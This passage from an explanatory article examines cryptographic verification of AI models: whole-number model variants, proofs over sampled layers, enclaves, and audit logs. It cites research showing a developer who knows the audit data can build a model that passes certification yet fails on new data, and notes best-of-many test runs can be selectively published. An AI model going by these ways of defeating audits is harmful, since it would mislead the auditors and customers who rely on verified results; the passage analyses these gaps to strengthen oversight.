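Sable and FlashProve both prove the behaviour of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary language models round their calculations, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order in which it adds numbers, so there is no single exact result to prove. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Llama 4 differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores may change less, since Sable's versions of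 two newer Qwen models came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. Unless the developer sells the whole-number version, the proof covers a model that closely resembles the product but is not identical to it.

Checking only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves selected layers of a model and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a proof covered eight randomly chosen layers of an 80-layer model, it would always catch a provider that swapped the whole model, but it would catch one that tampered with a single layer only one time in ten. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, also uses sampling and never reads the parts of a model that a reply did not need.

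*Beyond Training* (2026) judged in September that zero-knowledge proofs for leading models still needed research, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. FlashProve has since made the technical obstacle look smaller, but it is a prototype, and the published measurements are for Meta's model, not Claude.

Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would not replace the enclave in the Gemini pilot. The proof can hide the weights from the evaluator, but the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them.

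### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid record for Jigsaw's classifier would establish that it got 900 of those 1,000 comments right. Whether that score would hold on other comments depends on how the auditor chose the test and whether Jigsaw knew the test in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer who knew the audit data could prepare a model that scored over 99% on that data and under 30% on new data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable, often because they allowed public test data.

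As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose test data that are independent of the model and its training. In practice, Jigsaw would have to commit to version 5 before the auditor selected the comments, and the auditor would need new comments for later audits. The public log could help show that the model's hash was recorded before the comments were selected.

This remedy works only for data like the test data. Epic could have obtained a flawless attestation for the accuracy of its first sepsis model, based on billing codes, and Michigan's doctors would still have had the same poor alerts. Each hospital's copy of the second version would have its own hash, so a record for Emory's copy would not cover the model used at Michigan.

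Tests that a developer runs but doesn't report are harder to deal with. An enclave can record every question and answer in a run, which would meet Tang's demand for a complete transcript. But a developer could run a public test ten times and publish only the best record, which would still be complete and validly signed. If only the auditor has the questions, and every run goes into the log, readers can count the attempts at that test, but not the tests the developer ran on its own computers.

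Tang's escrow would let people examine a model once it was safe to release, for example after public models had overtaken it on every risk the developer tracked. They could confirm its hash, replay the transcript and run tests the developer had never published. The results would come too late for most customers, but a developer that expected them would have reason to be more careful about what it left out.
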